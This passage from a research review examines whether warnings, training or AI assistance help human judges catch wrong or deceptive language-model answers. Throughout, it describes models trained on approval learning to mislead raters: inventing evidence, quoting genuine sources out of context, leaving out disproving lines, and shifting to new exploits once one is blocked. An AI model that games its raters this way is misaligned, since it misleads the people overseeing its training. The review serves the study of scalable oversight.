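Warnings can also change how the sender behaves. In interpersonal deception theory, liars adjust when they notice doubt, and a warned judge may show more doubt. In *Can Humans Detect AI?*, Tabach (2026) studied a related case in which the writers were warned instead of the judges. Twenty-one people wrote short opinion pieces about remote work with a chatbot's help. Twelve of them had read that an AI detection tool would analyse their text. Then 251 judges compared pairs of pieces, one from each group, and chose the one they thought a human had written.

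The judges chose the warned writer's piece in 54.1% of 1,999 comparisons. Tabach reports a p-value of 0.0002, but the test treats every comparison as independent. The comparisons all involve the same 41 pieces by 21 writers, so the real uncertainty is much greater.

The result is also weak evidence that warned writers became better at disguising AI text. One of them never used the chatbot, and judges correctly picked that writer's two pieces as human 72% and 76% of the time. Without this writer, the warned group's share falls to 52.1%. Most writers in both groups pasted in at least one of the chatbot's replies almost word for word, and Tabach found no clear difference in style between the groups.

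### The missing experiment

No published experiment seems to have warned judges about a model trained on approval and then measured how many of its wrong answers they accepted. None of the 18 studies that Blanchard and colleagues tabulate compares a model before and after such training. The flattering chatbot and the political persuaders followed instructions, and Zhu and colleagues prepared the wrong answers in advance.

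Researchers could fill this gap by extending Wen and colleagues' reading task, after correcting the faults in its training code. Judges would read arguments from the model before and after RLHF. One group would first see a neutral notice, another a general warning that convincing answers may be wrong, and a third a specific warning, such as advice to check who is speaking in each quotation. Comparing how often each group accepts wrong answers would show whether a warning reverses the effect of training, and which kind of warning works better.

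The researchers would need to include questions that both versions of the model got right as well as questions that both got wrong. If they measured only how often judges accept wrong answers, they couldn't tell whether a warning had made judges more discerning or only stricter.

The experiment would have to be larger than the original. If a warning undid half of the rise in false acceptance seen with Wen and colleagues' task-specific reward model, researchers would need about 260 judgements of wrong answers in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the effect. Testing whether the warning helps judges more with the trained model's answers than with the initial model's would take about 520 per group. Both figures assume independent judgements, so the real numbers would be higher.

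Researchers could also warn the raters whose judgements train the reward model. This might produce a more honest model, but it could also lead the model to mislead raters in a different way. Wei and colleagues' prosecutors invented more evidence when the juror was more doubtful, and when Lyu and colleagues blocked the first pattern a model exploited, it began exploiting another. To find out whether the warning reduced convincing errors or only changed their form, researchers could ask new judges to compare models trained with warned and unwarned raters.

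## What happens when judges are trained

Researchers can teach judges what to look for or how to check an answer, rather than only warn them to be careful. Psychologists have tried this with lie detection since the early 1980s. In *Does Training Improve the Detection of Deception?* (2016), Hauch, Sporer and colleagues combined 30 studies that compared trained judges with untrained ones. On average, training raised accuracy by 0.33 standard deviations, so a typical trained judge did better than about 63% of untrained judges.

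Eleven of the studies reported lies and truths separately. Training improved the recognition of lies by 0.42 standard deviations but hardly changed the recognition of truths (0.06), so it seems to have made judges better at telling lies from truths rather than just stricter. The effect on truths varied widely between studies, though, partly because some courses taught the signs of lying and others the signs of honesty.

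| Aim of the course | Effect on recognising lies | Effect on recognising truths |
|---|---|---|
| Detecting lies | 0.55 | −0.05 |
| Detecting truths | 0.25 | 0.78 |

Courses on the content of a statement worked best, with an average effect on accuracy of 0.65. Courses on body language and tone of voice averaged 0.28, and only telling judges whether they had been right averaged 0.19. This fits the evidence that the outward signs of lying are faint. *A test of the micro-expressions training tool*, by Jordan, Brimbal and colleagues, reports a later experiment with 90 people in which training in reading fleeting facial expressions did not improve lie detection.

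Training courses of 20 minutes or less had no effect on average, while longer ones had effects of 0.39 to 0.49. The true benefit may be smaller, because published studies reported an average effect of 0.37 and unpublished ones 0.20.

### Teaching common persuasion strategies

In *A misinformation playbook sharpens judgement without breeding cynicism*, Guo, Ye and colleagues (2026) taught judges how false claims usually try to persuade. They analysed 214,646 claims that fact-checkers had reviewed in 51 languages, and sorted the tactics into 13 groups. Appeals to authority and to emotion each appeared in about 65% of the claims. Conspiracy theories tended to appear with fabricated information and appeals to fear.

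The researchers then divided 749 American adults into five groups. The first received no briefing, and the second received a prompt to think about accuracy. The third learned the strategies, and the fourth read a reminder that using a persuasion strategy does not make a claim false. The fifth received the "full briefing", which combined the strategies with the reminder. People who learned the strategies also practised spotting them in three claims and received feedback.

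Everyone then rated how believable 20 claims were on a scale from 1 to 7. Seven were true, and GPT-4o had written the other 13. Guo and colleagues measured discernment as the average rating of true claims minus the average rating of false ones, a simpler measure than d′.

The full briefing increased this difference by 0.23 points compared with no briefing, but the increase was not statistically significant (p = 0.39). The increase was 0.42 points on claims about unfamiliar topics (95% confidence interval 0.03 to 0.80) and 0.04 on familiar topics (−0.43 to 0.50). In a preregistered test, the effect of the briefings depended on familiarity (p = 0.0004). But the intervals for the full briefing overlap considerably, so the size of its advantage on unfamiliar topics is uncertain.

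There are two further reasons for caution. Participants rated their own familiarity after the briefing, which could have influenced those ratings. Only 85% of people in the groups that learned the strategies finished the study, compared with 92% in the other groups, so those who stayed may have been more motivated.

The briefing did not make people cynical, as average belief in true claims was 5.08 or 5.09 in all five groups. In an exploratory comparison, the full briefing lowered belief in false claims by 0.23 points (0.01 to 0.45). Better discernment would produce this pattern, though the study used ratings rather than verdicts and so gives no false acceptance rate.

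### Why the reminder mattered

Guo and colleagues gave the same briefings to two language models and had them rate claims while answering as simulated Americans. The table shows the difference between each model's ratings of true and false claims. The Gemini column covers only claims for which that model reported having no reliable facts, so the two columns are not directly comparable.

| Briefing | GPT-4o-mini, all claims | Gemini 2.5 Flash, claims without known facts |
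|---|---|---|
| None | 0.77 | 0.88 |
| Accuracy prompt | 0.77 | 1.16 |
| Strategies only | 1.61 | 0.44 |
| Strategies and reminder | 2.06 | 1.96 |

Briefing Gemini on the strategies without the reminder halved its discernment. Its average rating of true claims fell from 5.26 to 4.82, while its rating of false claims did not. Accurate news also quotes authorities and describes frightening events, so a judge who treats these features as signs of falsehood will reject true claims. When the briefing included the reminder, Gemini rated true claims higher and false claims lower than it had with no briefing.

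The strategies alone improved GPT-4o-mini's discernment, so it did not need the reminder in the same way. Adding the reminder mostly spread its ratings further apart, and the two strategy briefings were about equal on a measure based only on how the claims ranked. People who learned the strategies without the reminder did not become more doubtful of true claims either. The evidence that the reminder prevents harm therefore comes from only one model.

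Earlier lessons did produce the general doubt that Guo and colleagues were trying to avoid. "Inoculation" games such as *Bad News* show players weakened examples of manipulative techniques and explain why they mislead. The original test of that game used 18 false tweets and only three true ones, so it could hardly detect a drop in belief in true tweets. Graham, Skov and colleagues (2023), in *Mixed News about the Bad News Game*, repeated the test four times with more true tweets and 353 students in total. Among those who played *Bad News*, belief in false tweets fell by 0.58 standard deviations and belief in true tweets by 0.51, and players did not get better at telling the two apart.

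*Gamified inoculation interventions do not improve discrimination between true and fake news* (Modirrousta-Galian and Higham) reached the same conclusion from five earlier studies of *Bad News* and a similar game. But *A Signal Detection Theory Meta-Analysis of Psychological Inoculation Against Misinformation* (Simchon, Zipori and colleagues, 2025) reanalysed 33 experiments with 37,025 participants and found that both games and videos improved discernment without making people more sceptical overall. Its evidence base is much larger, although co-author Sander van der Linden helped to develop *Bad News*.

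Adding practice may strengthen the case for the games. Leder, Schellinger and colleagues report in *Feedback Exercises Boost Discernment of Misinformation for Gamified Inoculation Interventions* that players show better discernment when they also complete exercises with feedback.

### Lessons about AI

Other lessons teach people how language models work, and the shortest of these had the worst result. Puppart and Aru (2025), in *Short-term AI literacy intervention does not reduce over-reliance on incorrect ChatGPT recommendations*, gave 36 Estonian school students eight mathematics puzzles with ChatGPT's answers, half of them wrong. Nineteen students first spent about four minutes reading a text about how ChatGPT works, its limitations and how to use it. The others read only a general introduction. The values of d′ and c in the table come from each group's overall acceptance rates.

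| Group | Correct answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General introduction | 80.9% | 55.9% | 0.73 | −0.51 |
| Lesson on ChatGPT | 63.2% | 48.7% | 0.37 | −0.15 |

The fall in students' acceptance of wrong answers was not statistically significant, but the fall in their acceptance of correct answers was (p = 0.025). The share of answers they judged correctly dropped from 62.5% to about 57%. With so few students, this drop could be due to chance, but there is no sign of the improvement the lesson was meant to bring.

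A longer lesson with practice did better. Clerc, Abdelghani and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Students to Question the Machine*, studied 116 French pupils, 76 of whom had attended a two-hour workshop where they evaluated a model's answers and revised their prompts. Two days later, the pupils solved science problems with a chatbot, starting from suggested prompts, some of which left out information the chatbot needed. After accepting one of these poor prompts, workshop pupils asked a follow-up question 59% of the time, compared with 28% for the others. Their judgements of whether an answer was correct also followed the quality of the prompt more closely.

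These pupils had learned a routine for checking answers rather than a list of warning signs, which may explain the better result. But the researchers assigned whole classes by timetable, not individual pupils at random, and another 27 pupils who attended the workshop missed the test.

In *Train Yourself as an LLM*, Fan, Ge and colleagues (2026) had people play the part of a language model for about 15 minutes. Players predicted the next word, imitated example answers and chose the answers that a reward model would score highest. They then talked with a chatbot that asked for a charity donation, asked for money without giving a cause, or promoted certain hotels. Among the 274 participants, players had 42% lower odds of being persuaded than people who had watched a video on the history of AI. The estimate is imprecise (95% confidence interval 4% to 65%), and participants gave no real money.

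Persuasion fell for legitimate requests as well as for the malicious one, a limitation Fan and colleagues acknowledge. The game also raised people's scores on a questionnaire about their understanding of AI, but those scores did not explain the drop in persuasion. The game may have made people more resistant without making them much better at telling good advice from bad.

A lesson can also change what the model writes, because trained users prompt it differently. Koyuturk, Guidotti and Ognibene (2026), in *The Hidden Cost of Contextual Sycophancy*, had 60 people rank items by their usefulness for survival, first alone and then with GPT-4o. Some learned to leave their own assumptions out of prompts and to ask for criticism and evidence, while others learned general prompting skills. After the first kind of lesson, the model was less likely to rank a user's mistaken choices in the same positions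 as the user had. It still repeated those choices about as often, and people's final rankings were no more accurate.

### Experts, time and assistance

Professional raters have more experience than most of these participants, and often more time. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) at OpenAI tested contractors from the pool that rated answers for ChatGPT's training. The contractors had a median of five years' experience with Python and could run the code and consult manuals. They spent about 50 minutes reviewing each program, five times as long as Wen and colleagues' students had. AI critics still caught far more of the planted bugs. The researchers mostly blamed short reviews and gaps in the contractors' knowledge of particular software libraries. They did not vary the time allowed, so the study cannot show how much extra time helps.

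Help from a critic reduced false acceptance, but the critics also reported bugs that did not exist. Contractors working with a critic caught about as many bugs as the critic did alone and reported fewer imaginary ones. The critics also found hundreds of errors in ChatGPT training data that raters had marked "flawless", so false acceptances had already reached the training process.

Experts also miss errors when they check an automated judge. *EduPanel* (2026) describes a system of AI agents that rates teaching videos. The researchers planted errors in its output, and experts flagged 44% of them, along with 10% of the correct outputs, so they could tell the two apart to some extent. They seldom changed their own ratings after seeing the system's, whether it was right or wrong, so they usually didn't copy the errors they missed.

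The form of assistance also matters. Google DeepMind researchers tested ten forms in *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025), where raters checked sentences written by the Gemini model. An AI checker judged 87.7% of 1,918 sentences correctly, while individual people judged 75.1% correctly. On the 280 sentences where the checker was least confident, the majority verdict of human raters was correct 71.3% of the time, compared with 60.5% for the checker. Leaving those sentences to people raised overall accuracy to 89.3%.

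When those people also saw the search results and quotations the checker had found, overall accuracy reached 91.3%. Seeing the checker's explanation, verdict and confidence made them rely on it too much. Seeing only the evidence helped them when the checker was right and did no harm when it was wrong, so they were not just copying its opinion. These figures are for overall accuracy, and the false acceptance rate might have changed by a different amount.

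As raters became more skilled, the evidence stopped helping them, and the forms of assistance that pushed them towards a verdict made their judgments worse. Working with an assistant also doesn't necessarily teach people to judge well without one. *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation* (2025) found that people judged news more accurately with a chatbot's help, but their accuracy without it declined over four weeks.

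### When the sender can adapt to the lesson

All of these lessons were tested against senders that did not change afterwards. If a developer trains raters and then uses their verdicts to train a model, the model may learn whatever kinds of deception the lesson left out. An invented example using Lyu and colleagues' measure of exposure shows how. A model earns three mistaken rewards per training step from made-up quotations and two from genuine quotations taken out of context. Raters then learn to check that each quotation exists, which cuts the rewards for made-up quotations to 0.6 per step. Total mistaken rewards fall from 5 to 2.6 per step, but misleading use of genuine quotations now has the higher exposure.

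The closest evidence comes from automated judges. Lyu and colleagues, for example, found that blocking one flaw shifted exploitation to another. McAleese and colleagues saw a similar change in people who wrote errors for a critic to find. Asking contractors to plant bugs that the critic missed in at least one of three attempts made the bugs noticeably subtler and harder for both the researchers and the critics to find.

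Guo and colleagues' stress test is more encouraging. They gave the persuasion strategies to the model that wrote false claims, which raised the claims' average believability from 2.68 to as much as 2.94. The full briefing lowered the most believable group of claims to about 2.36, below the original average. But the model only followed instructions and never learned from the briefed judges' reactions. All the claims were false, so the test couldn't show whether the briefing helped judges tell true claims from false ones or only made them believe less.

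The judges were also simulated, and the briefing had helped GPT-4o-mini much more than it helped people. Fan and colleagues found a similar difference. About 32% of their untrained participants agreed to pay the chatbot that asked for money without a cause, whereas OpenAI had reported success rates of up to 57% when the target was another model.

Nobody seems to have taught human raters a model's tactics and then retrained the model against those raters. Even the most successful kind of lie-detection training, which focuses on the content of statements, may work poorly in that case. It teaches, for example, that true accounts tend to contain more detail and a more logical structure. This helps when a liar has to invent details under pressure, but a language model can add details to a wrong answer as easily as to a right one. Wei and colleagues' prosecutors did so when the juror asked for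 specific proof.

Some defences, such as an opponent in a debate or access to sources, do not require the judge to recognise a tactic. *Overreliance in Writing Tasks* (2026) cites an experiment in which explanations raised people's trust in both right and wrong suggestions, while clickable sources made them less likely to accept wrong ones. Sources alone are not enough, since the readers in Wen and colleagues' study had the whole passage but too little time to read it. Someone other than the sender also needs to choose the evidence, or the sender can leave out the line that disproves its answer, as the advisers in Khan and colleagues' study did.

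Independent tests offer similar protection for programs. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* found that in 35% to 70% of cases where a model judge accepted a wrong program, depending on the models involved, the judge had run only tests that appeared in the arguments it was judging. Likewise, in at least 89% of false acceptances on a set of visual puzzles, the judge adopted the sender's rule and repeated the sender's examples without trying the rule on the case that mattered.

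The tests must also be hard to predict. The students in Wen and colleagues' study wrote their own tests, but chose easy inputs much like the ones the model had trained on. Random inputs, with the results checked against a slow but simple program known to be correct, would have caught errors like the one in the array problem, even if the tester knew nothing about how the model tends to mislead.
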